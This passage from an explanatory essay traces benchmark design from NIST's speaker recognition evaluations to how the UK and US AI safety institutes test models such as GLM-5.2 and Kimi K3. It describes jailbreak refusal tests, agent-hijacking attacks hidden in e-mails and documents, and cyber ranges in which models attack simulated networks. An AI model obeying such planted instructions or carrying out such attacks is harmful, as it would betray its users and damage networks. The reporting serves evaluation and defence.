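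NIST also warned participants about an artifact. Telephones had two kinds of microphone, carbon-button and electret, and a system could recognize the telephone instead of the voice. When a target used the same phone number in training and testing, almost all the impostors called from other numbers, which made them easier to reject. NIST called this condition "not really a fair test" and reported it separately. The primary result used only cases where the training and test calls came from different numbers, both calls used electret microphones, and the test recording had 25 to 35 seconds of speech. Lincoln Laboratory had a similar problem when its simulated attacks came from different machines than the normal traffic, but nobody published evidence of that until years later.

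### Setting the cost of each error in advance

NIST's main measure was the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates:

C = Cmiss × Pmiss × Ptarget + Cfa × Pfa × (1 − Ptarget)

Pmiss is the share of target trials in which the system wrongly answers no, and Pfa is the share of impostor trials in which it wrongly answers yes. Cmiss and Cfa are the costs assigned to each kind of error. Ptarget is the assumed share of trials in which the target is speaking. Until 2010, NIST set Cmiss at 10, Cfa at 1, and Ptarget at 0.01.

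System A, with 10% misses and 1% false alarms, then costs 10 × 0.10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0199. System B, with 5% misses and 3% false alarms, costs 0.0347. The table compares both with a useless system that always answers no. The last row uses the weights NIST introduced in 2010, when it set both costs to 1 and lowered the target rate to 0.001.

| Measure | A: 10% misses, 1% false alarms | B: 5% misses, 3% false alarms | Always answers no |
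|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's cost before 2010 | 0.0199 | 0.0347 | 0.1 |
| Plain average of the two error rates | 5.5% | 4% | 50% |
| NIST's cost in 2010 | 0.0101 | 0.0300 | 0.001 |

If developers chose a measure after seeing the results, B's developer could truthfully report the lowest average error and A's the lowest cost, so each could claim to have the best system. NIST prevented this by publishing the weights used to calculate the cost before anyone received the recordings.

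The weights suit searching many calls for one rare voice. A service that checks whether callers are who they claim to be would need different weights, because most of its callers are genuine. Gonzalez-Rodriguez points out in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* that the same software can serve both uses with different thresholds. A low detection cost is therefore good evidence that a system suits NIST's chosen use, but weaker evidence that it suits any other.

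NIST's scoring assumed that one trial in 100 was a target trial, but in the 2004 test data about one in 11 was. NIST measured the two error rates separately and then weighted them for a setting in which targets are rare, so it could include many target trials without understating the importance of false alarms. The DARPA intrusion tests also had far more attacks than a real network would, but their scoring did not correct for this.

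By 2006 NIST divided the cost by 0.1, the cost of always answering no. On that scale, A scores 0.199, B scores 0.347, and anything above 1 is worse than always answering no, according to Przybocki, Martin and Le (2006) in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*.

### The DET curve and the threshold

The detection cost describes a system at one threshold. Participants also submitted a confidence score for each trial, so NIST could calculate the miss and false alarm rates at every threshold. Plotting the two rates against each other gives the detection error tradeoff (DET) curve, which NIST introduced in 1996. Both rates are shares of trials, whereas Lincoln Laboratory measured false alarms per day.

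On ordinary axes, the curves of good systems crowd together in the corner near zero. A DET plot stretches the axes so that small error rates are easier to read. To do this, it replaces each error rate p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. Suppose impostor scores follow a bell curve with mean 0, target scores follow one with mean d, and both have a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold t,

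Φ⁻¹(Pfa) = −t and Φ⁻¹(Pmiss) = t − d

Adding the two equations eliminates t:

Φ⁻¹(Pmiss) + Φ⁻¹(Pfa) = −d

This curve is a straight line that moves toward the lower left as d, the separation between targets and impostors, increases. Real curves are often close to straight, so a reader can see whether one system is better at every threshold or the two curves cross.

If d is 3, both error rates are 6.7% at a threshold of 1.5. This equal error rate is a popular summary of the whole curve. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the same system misses 25% of targets, and at 0.1% it misses 54%. NIST concentrated on that part of the curve, where false alarms are much rarer than misses.

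NIST required participants to choose a threshold before they knew the answers, because anyone who uses such a system has to do the same. With NIST's original weights, the best threshold for this imaginary system is about 2.26, for a cost of 0.035. A developer who chose 1.5, where the two error rates are equal, would get a cost of 0.073, about twice as high, even though the software separates the voices just as well. NIST marked both the actual cost and the lowest possible cost on the DET curve, so readers could tell whether a poor result came from the scores or from the threshold. Gonzalez-Rodriguez considers the choice of threshold perhaps the most critical part of an entry.

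In 2006 NIST also offered a measure that did not depend on one set of costs. Participants could submit a likelihood ratio s for each trial, which is the probability of the recording if the target is speaking divided by its probability if someone else is. The new measure was

Cllr = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/s) over target trials + average of log₂(1 + s) over impostor trials]

The measure averages a logarithmic penalty from each trial, and confident errors raise it sharply. If a system reports a ratio of 1,000 for an impostor, the penalty for that trial is almost 10, whereas for a ratio of 1/1,000 it would be only about 0.001. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, which favors neither answer, scores 1. Someone with accurate ratios can calculate the right threshold for any use by dividing Cfa × (1 − Ptarget) by Cmiss × Ptarget. NIST's original weights give a threshold of 9.9, and those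 of 2010 give 999. Gonzalez-Rodriguez recommends likelihood ratios especially for forensic work, where the costs and the target rate depend on the case and the legal system.

### What NIST changed between rounds

The basic task stayed the same. A system still had to decide whether a given person was speaking, whatever the words, and give both a decision and a score. But NIST kept changing the recordings to test particular weaknesses. Some of the changes that Gonzalez-Rodriguez lists are:

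| Year | New in that round | Trials in the required test |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Speakers fluent in English and Arabic, Mandarin, Russian or Spanish | about 26,000 |
| 2006 | Fuller use of recordings from eight types of microphone | about 54,000 |
| 2008 | Face-to-face interviews as well as telephone calls | almost 100,000 |
| 2010 | Unusually loud and quiet speech, and new error costs | about 750,000 |
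| 2012 | Added noise, new rules on known speakers, and another change of costs | about 1.4 million |

The new conditions showed where systems made more errors, which a single error rate for speaker recognition would have hidden. When the training speech came from a telephone, the equal error rate was about 2% for telephone test recordings and between 4% and 8% for other microphones. The rate rose from about 3% to 8% when a speaker used one language in training and another in the test. Shortening the test speech from 30 seconds to 3 raised the rate from 6% to 15%.

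The 2010 change of costs made false alarms about 100 times as important, relative to misses, as they had been. A system now needed a false alarm rate below 0.1% to beat one that always answered no. With 10,000 impostor trials, a rate of 0.1% produces about ten errors, too few to compare good systems reliably, so NIST made the test much larger. Participants adapted to the new measure at once. *ABC system description for NIST SRE 2010* (2010) describes how one team organized its development data around the new costs.

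In 2012 NIST dropped the rule against using information about other targets. Most of the targets had taken part in earlier evaluations, and participants received all of those targets' old speech in advance. *Effects of the New Testing Paradigm of the 2012 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Martin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared impostors who were on the list of targets with impostors who were not. On telephone calls, a leading system did better with the impostors on the list, presumably because it could recognize them as other targets.

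In a talk recorded by SuperLectures, the organizers said they had wanted to see what developers could do with more data and more time, and to collect data more efficiently. But the new rule meant that trials were no longer independent and that results depended more on which speakers NIST had chosen, which made error rates harder to estimate. Having data on the impostors seemed not to help with the interview recordings, but only because that data came from a single telephone call per impostor.

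### Better systems or easier recordings

New recordings protect a test from tuning and contamination, but error rates can then fall simply because the recordings are easier. NIST faced this problem in 2001, when systems seemed to have improved, and Martin and Przybocki (2001), in *The NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, examined whether the progress was measurable. Przybocki and colleagues later plotted the best landline results from different years together and found only small differences between 1998 and 2001. That comparison offers little evidence of a breakthrough in 2001, though systems could still have improved if the recordings were getting harder.

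In 2004, with eight conversations of training speech per target, the best system did worse than the best systems of the previous two years. Przybocki and colleagues blamed the new recordings. Every target now used a different phone number in the test than in training, whereas some had previously used the same one. All the training calls for a target came from one number, so systems had less chance to learn how a voice sounds on different telephones. Some calls were also cellular, while the earlier ones had all been landline calls.

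In 2005 the best system had about half the equal error rate of the previous year's best, and at a miss rate of 10% it raised about one-fifteenth as many false alarms. Seven systems did at least as well as the 2004 winner. To find out how much of the improvement came from easier recordings rather than better systems, a couple of participants ran their "mothballed" 2004 systems on the 2005 recordings. For example, if the error rate fell from 10% to 5% between two years, and the old system had a 9% error rate on the new recordings, easier recordings would account for one point of the improvement and better systems for four. The 2005 recordings turned out to be slightly easier, but this explained only a small part of the gain.

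Cornell's researchers used the same method in TREC when they ran eight years of their systems on every year's collection. The method can exaggerate progress because developers build systems for the conditions of their time. An old system may do badly on new recordings because they are unfamiliar, not because they are harder for everyone. The method also depends on volunteers. In 2008, 46 sites entered 107 systems, but there was only one mothballed system. A change of measure can also prevent an exact repeat. The ABC team entered its 2008 system again in 2010, but with a calibration step applied to its scores.

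NIST also kept some old conditions in the new tests. In 2004 it scored 30-second recordings as well as whole conversations, because most earlier tests had used that length. It could also score the landline calls alone for a closer comparison with previous years, though with fewer recordings and wider margins of error.

For 2006 NIST reused some of the 2005 recordings, mainly to get enough English speakers with at least eight training conversations. This also saved money, and Przybocki and colleagues said the cost of collecting data was "always an issue". But participants already had those recordings and commonly trained their systems on data from earlier rounds, so reuse weakened the protection that new data had given.

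The best evidence on long-term progress came from outside NIST. *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT* (Matějka, Plchot and colleagues, 2019) tested five generations of methods on NIST data from 2004 to 2018. BUT, the Brno University of Technology, had taken part in NIST's evaluations since 2006. For each test year, the researchers trained every method only on data that had been available by then. Newer methods usually did better. On the 2006 test, a single neural network method developed later beat the combination of 11 systems that Brno and its partners had entered.

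The study also separates the effect of better methods from the effect of more training data. When the researchers retrained the method behind Brno's best single system of 2006, it scored better than the original system had, because they added older telephone recordings that the Brno team had not used. The neural method did poorly on the 2004 test, when there was probably too little data to train it, so researchers at the time would have been right to prefer a simpler method.

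Matějka and colleagues also trained systems only on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube, to compare the difficulty of the NIST tests. They concluded that NIST's data had become harder over time. But a test's difficulty depends partly on the training data, and celebrity interviews may resemble some of NIST's recordings more than others. They had to leave out the 2012 test because its rules and measure were too different. Because NIST had changed how it weighted errors, they compared years by the equal error rate, though they considered it of little practical use.

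### What participants learned to optimize

Participants adapted to the contest itself despite the new recordings. Combining several systems almost always lowers the detection cost a little, so teams formed large consortia and combined all their systems. Brno's consortium combined 18 systems in 2016. Gonzalez-Rodriguez describes such entries as valid but unrealistic, since few users would run dozens of systems to check one voice. Participants also copied what had worked in earlier rounds, until many entries differed only in small details. Promising new methods could rarely match mature ones at first, so the contest indirectly penalized risky ideas.

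The amount of work required also kept newcomers out. By 2014, a new participant had to process hundreds of hours of speech before testing an idea. NIST therefore ran a simpler contest that year. It replaced each recording with an i-vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that summarizes the voice and the channel. An online scoreboard gave immediate scores on about 40% of the test data. This attracted many participants but allowed them to tune their systems to the scoreboard, so NIST used the rest of the data for the official result.

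### Harder tasks in speech recognition

DARPA and NIST followed a different strategy in tests of speech recognition, where the task is to write down the words: they moved to a harder kind of speech when error rates on one kind became low. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The tests of the late 1980s used sentences that people read aloud from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The tests of the 1990s used newspaper articles, with much larger vocabularies, then news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Later tests used recordings of meetings, where people interrupt one another and sit far from the microphone.

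A chart of these results therefore has several separate falling lines, each starting higher than the previous one ended. Readers can compare points on the same line if the data were similarly difficult, but they can't compare points on different lines. The new tasks also showed that the earlier success had been narrow. In 2005, long after systems had become good at transcribing sentences read aloud, NIST gave speaker recognition participants automatic transcripts of telephone calls in which about 20% of the words were still wrong.

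### Released data and sequestered data

NIST kept the recordings in its speaker evaluations secret only until it sent them to participants, who then had them on their own computers for three weeks. It withheld the answers and relied on participants not to listen to the recordings, but a dishonest participant could have compared the voices by ear. The short deadline and the large number of trials would have made this tedious.

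After a round, the recordings became ordinary research data. The cellular speech from the 2001 evaluation, for instance, was available under license by the next year (Przybocki and Martin 2002, *2001 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Corpus*). This access made the Brno study possible. Once recordings are public, outsiders can test new methods on them for decades and look for artifacts, as Mahoney and Chan did with DARPA's network traffic. But NIST then needs new recordings for the next round.

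Sequestered data never leave the evaluator's machines. Developers send in their software, and the evaluator runs it. The evaluator can reuse the same items for years and compare new systems directly with old ones, without having to choose between new data and comparable results. The main drawback is that participants can't examine their own errors or check the labels. They have to trust the evaluator, who may not notice an artifact that a participant would have found quickly.

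Hiding the test items also does not completely prevent tuning, because developers learn something about the items from every score. A developer who submits 100 variants and keeps the best will report a false gain without seeing any of the items. The evaluator can limit the number of submissions, report rounded scores, or reserve some items for a final test.

### Face recognition software sent to NIST

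NIST had years of experience with this arrangement from testing face recognition. Since 2017 it has accepted software continuously, in a program long known as the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Developers send a compiled program built to NIST's technical specifications, and NIST runs it on its own computers. The test images include visa photographs and police mugshots, which NIST could not have distributed to companies around the world. Withholding them protects the people in the photographs as well as the test.

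The basic measures for face recognition are much the same as for speaker recognition. A program compares two photographs and gives a similarity score. NIST then calculates how often the program fails to match two pictures of the same person and how often it matches pictures of different people. Because NIST runs the software itself, it can also study questions the developers did not choose. In 2019 it ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs to compare error rates between demographic groups. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Under the older speech arrangement, NIST would have had to ask every participant to process the pictures and return the results.

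An evaluator that holds the software can also run last year's program on this year's images without asking anyone to find it or make it work. The speaker evaluations, by contrast, needed volunteers to keep old systems and run them again.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

On July 24, 2026, NIST (2026) published a road map for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a broader program of this kind meant to test AI models on hidden data from many fields. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the testing period.

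The three initial tasks all involve image analysis. In each, a model receives an image and text and has to answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them:

| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting measurements of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking possible variants in a human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

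The public safety task uses the same type of measure as the speaker evaluations because missing a real emergency and reporting a false one also have different consequences. But it has only 3,000 trials, far fewer than the speaker evaluations. A model that raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless images would raise at most three in the whole test. AITE can distinguish good models from bad ones on this task, but it cannot measure the very low false alarm rates that an operator watching hundreds of cameras would need.

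Participants can provide either data or models. A data provider contributes a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how leading models perform on it without running a test. This could reduce Godfrey's gap, the difference between contest results and results on the sponsor's own task, because the organization with the problem supplies the data. A model provider learns how its model compares with others on the same items. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as its capacity allows.

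NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is not secret but needs restricted handling. But the road map lists security good enough for such data as a goal for the finished program, so a provider of sensitive data would want to know which protections exist now.

The results will appear on a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with their uncertainty. NIST plans to expand the program in four phases:

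1. It accepts a very limited number of additional tests and models, to work out how to cooperate with outside providers.
2. It accepts a small number and tries a wider range of tasks and ways of measuring them.
3. It accepts a large number and concentrates on scale.
4. It continues to grow and adapts to new needs.

NIST hopes to eventually run hundreds of tests automatically. It has set no dates for the phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many providers take part.

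NIST warns against concluding from these few tasks that a model will do about as well on new data or a new task. It thinks some generalization may become possible once there are many datasets. That is reasonable, but if providers mostly contribute image tasks, the average score will be a poor guide to performance on other kinds of work, however many tasks there are.

NIST also intends to add harder tasks as models improve, as it did in speech recognition, which will again make scores difficult to compare across years. A model that scores 90% on next year's test may be better or worse than one that scored 95% this year. Because NIST holds the data, it can keep running the original tests alongside the new ones, and it can run old models on new tasks if providers let it keep the models.

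At launch, AITE's overview listed results from only one model, "Example Model 1", an open-source model from fall 2025. One model is enough to check that the system works but not to make comparisons. Using an open-source model also avoided the hardest practical problem, which is testing a closed model on sequestered data. A face recognition developer sends NIST a compiled program, but the developer of a leading closed AI model would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior and probably the company's most valuable secret. If the company kept the weights and let NIST query the model over the internet instead, NIST would have to send out the test items, and the data would no longer be sequestered.

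## How AI safety institutes test models

AI safety institutes do much of their work by querying a company's model under a private agreement. A company may agree to this even if it will not send NIST the model's weights. The institute arranges access to a single model, often before its release, and runs a large set of tests on it itself.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff and describes its funding as substantial, without giving an amount.

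The American institute has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

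*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned as director of CAISI in July 2026 after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In April 2026 the center had six technical teams and a consortium of more than 280 member organizations, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*.

The center has no power of its own to make developers submit models. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems.

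### One model at a time

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of tests of just over 30 systems, according to Longterm Wiki. TREC handles more than twice as many entrants in a single year because the entrants run their own systems. An AI safety institute runs all the systems itself and can fit the tests to the model.

An institute can study questions that a contest can't. NIST (2026) notes that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to attempt an attack gives no evidence about whether it could carry one out, so the institute needs a version that will try. The drawback is that no other entrants take the test at the same time, so the institute has to compare the model with others it tested earlier, perhaps with different settings.

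Institutes can test an open-weight model without its developer's agreement, because anyone can download the weights and run it. Most of the individual models that CAISI has publicly assessed since mid-2025 are Chinese and open-weight, so the best-documented American assessments are of models whose developers did not have to cooperate.

### The tests CAISI ran on GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. To check for mistakes in this setup, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. It completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17.

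CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results on nine capability tests. The table shows six of them and compares GLM-5.2 with two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores are percentages, followed by their standard errors.

| Test | What the model has to do | Test items | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known browser flaws | Public | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
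| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | Public | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | Internal | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | Public | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | Public | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
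| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Public | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

The other three are public sets of high school mathematics competition problems. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95% on each, so these tests no longer distinguish among strong models.

PortBench is the only one of the nine tests whose items CAISI keeps private. CAISI's other internal tests cover safeguards and security. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 was among the models compared, developed two of the public tests, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience. This doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.5, which scored lowest of the three American models on both.

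### One scale for many tests

CAISI combines these scores using item response theory, a method from research on school exams. It estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time. If model i has capability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of solving the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which here equals e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models, A and B, attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

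odds for A / odds for B = e^(θA − θB)

CAISI's charts show the gap between two models in points, with 400 points for every factor of ten in the odds:

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds for A / odds for B)

A gap of 120 points multiplies the odds by 10^0.3, or about 2. Doubling the odds roughly doubles the chance of success only on very hard tasks.

| Weaker model's chance of solving a task | Model 120 points higher | Model 400 points higher |
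|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The method's main advantage is that it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, including older ones that it no longer reports separately. If models A and B have scores on an old benchmark, and B and C have scores on a new one, CAISI can use B to estimate the gap between A and C. NIST's speaker recognition tests needed mothballed systems to make such comparisons.

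The main weakness is the assumption that the gap between two models is the same on every task. As a rough check, the published scores can be converted to points, which puts GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 at about 44 on FrontierScience, 58 on SWE-bench Verified, 120 on GPQA Diamond, 161 on ExploitBench, 227 on CTF-Archive and 278 on PortBench. Averages over tasks of unequal difficulty do not convert exactly, and the FrontierScience gap is only about one standard error, but the spread is too wide to be mostly chance. A buyer who wants help with science questions would see a much smaller gap than one who wants programs rewritten.

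The mix of tests affects the overall result, as the mix of attacks did in DARPA's trials. In an unweighted fit, every question counts equally, so SWE-bench Verified, with 489 problems, would have about 16 times the influence of one of the mathematics tests, which has 30. CAISI describes no weighting to correct for this.

The spread also bears on a dispute with the developer, Z.ai, which had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated software test it had created. GPT-5.5's much larger lead on this internal test would be expected if GLM-5.2 had learned some of the public problems in training. However, Opus 4.8 has about twice GLM-5.2's odds of success on both PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, which shows no sign of contamination. The two tests also require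 different skills. CAISI's result is good evidence against Z.ai's claim but weak evidence about why GLM-5.2 did worse.

On the combined scale, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. These comparisons don't measure how much damage someone could do with GLM-5.2.

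### What the error bars cover

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which mostly reflect the limited number of test items. A 95% interval extends about twice as far on each side. CAISI uses 95% intervals on its combined charts but standard errors on its charts of single tests, so readers who compare the two by eye will think the single-test results are more precise than they are.

Standard errors also understate uncertainty near the top of a scale. GPT-5.5 scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on the set of 30 mathematics problems, but a model that would fail 10% of such problems would still have about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right.

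The choice of settings can affect scores more than the number of items does, but the error bars don't account for it. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and without it the scores were 5% to 10% lower, a drop several times the standard error of about one point. Scores also depend on the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during a task, and on the software that connects the model to its tools. CAISI thinks differences in such settings explain why its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators.

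An evaluator can fix the test settings and publish them, as CAISI did. This makes comparisons between models fairer but does not settle how capable each model is, because a determined user can try other prompts and spend more.

### What CAISI concluded about safeguards

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's willingness to help with cyberattacks in two ways and got opposite results. In one test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In the other, it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. The first result alone would make the safeguards look more effective than they are, because an attacker can leave out the purpose.

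GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so it can't show whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. Finding that out requires a study of how much better people do with the model than without it. NIST has published a draft guide to such studies and is taking comments until February 2027.

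CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. For each situation, it chose whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success on another set. Using separate sets avoids overstating the success of an attack picked as the best of many.

None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that continually generated new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This evidence is limited, because CAISI ran the second experiment five times on a single type of attack. DARPA's intrusion detectors had also been weak against new attacks.

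The American models had an advantage in all these comparisons because CAISI tested their public versions, with any filters their developers had added, but ran GLM-5.2 without such filters. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 itself, but CAISI acknowledges that it does not show how Z.ai's own service would respond. Anyone who hosts the model can remove its trained refusals, so CAISI's results give only a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse it.

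### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

In 2025, CAISI's first assessment of this kind covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and raises concerns about censorship.

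CAISI used most of these methods again on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It reported separate scores on eight benchmarks. It also asked the model politically sensitive questions and measured how often the answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions since the DeepSeek assessment and warned against comparing the two sets of censorship scores directly.

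By April 2026, the main result was how many months a model trailed the leading American models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a combined measure that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The GLM-5.2 assessment used the same combined scale but left out cost and censorship.

Several tests appear in both the Kimi K2 and GLM-5.2 assessments. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% seven months later. The combined scale makes such comparisons more reliable because it draws on many tests, but fewer tests may be available when time is short. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release on July 16, 2026. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall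 cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes the estimate's wide interval to this reliance on one test. The interval accounts for having only 41 tasks, but probably not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at this type of work.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious type of attack on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

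*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports a standard set of tests but argues that the market should produce it rather than the government. CAISI already takes several of its tests from universities and companies. The article does not dispute CAISI's scores, but it warns that compulsory testing before release would slow American developers and might help them obstruct open-source competitors.

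A more serious worry is that CAISI is not the neutral scorer that the common task method requires. Its mandate includes representing American interests abroad and helping ensure American dominance of international standards, and its headline findings usually put American models ahead. On the other hand, it credited GLM-5.2 with better resistance to hijacking than other open-weight models. It also publishes its settings, and anyone can download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests, though nobody outside CAISI can repeat PortBench or the safeguards tests.

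### Cyber ranges

AISI at first adapted public hacking puzzles to test AI models. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which it defines as simulated networks, built by experts, in which a model has to complete a sequence of steps after gaining its first foothold.

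One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI can record how far each model gets, so it can compare models even when none of them finish. In the joint assessment, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but it shows that success is possible, which is often what a government wants to know about a dangerous ability. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once someone had given it access and told it to. They did not extend this conclusion to better-defended networks, because the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately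 planted route to the target.

These tests quickly become too easy for new models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. The next models improved faster than that, and by May they were starting to exceed the limits of AISI's tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

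AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. At the February rate, the length of task that models could handle would have doubled in that time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a business network whose security design had been reviewed and which had no intentionally planted route to compromise. AISI tested whether a model could find a way in by itself. It turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could get the models to do.

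Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the outcomes for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. AISI can no longer rank the two newest models by success rate, but they still differ in time and cost. The count for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out unfinished runs, and counting them as failures would lower its success rate.

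Zero Energy, though, is much stronger evidence about a level of ability than The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above 75%, and the designers had not left a route for it to find. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgment that both newer models had reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber capability. That conclusion still requires extrapolating from one simulated network to real ones.

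### Agreement between evaluators

The two institutes reached similar conclusions about Chinese models' cyber abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released four months earlier. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. This agreement makes a large error by either institute less likely, but the two work closely together, and a flaw in any test they share would affect both results.

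Reported scores for the same model on the same test can differ. CAISI reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in early July, and the joint assessment two weeks later reported 24% without explaining the change. The difference is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading models, but nearly three times the standard error CAISI had published.

Governments began testing models together before the American institute first changed its name. The US and British institutes jointly tested a model before its release in 2024, and that November the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of institutes in San Francisco. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has since published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with Australia's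 institute to work on evaluation methods and share findings.

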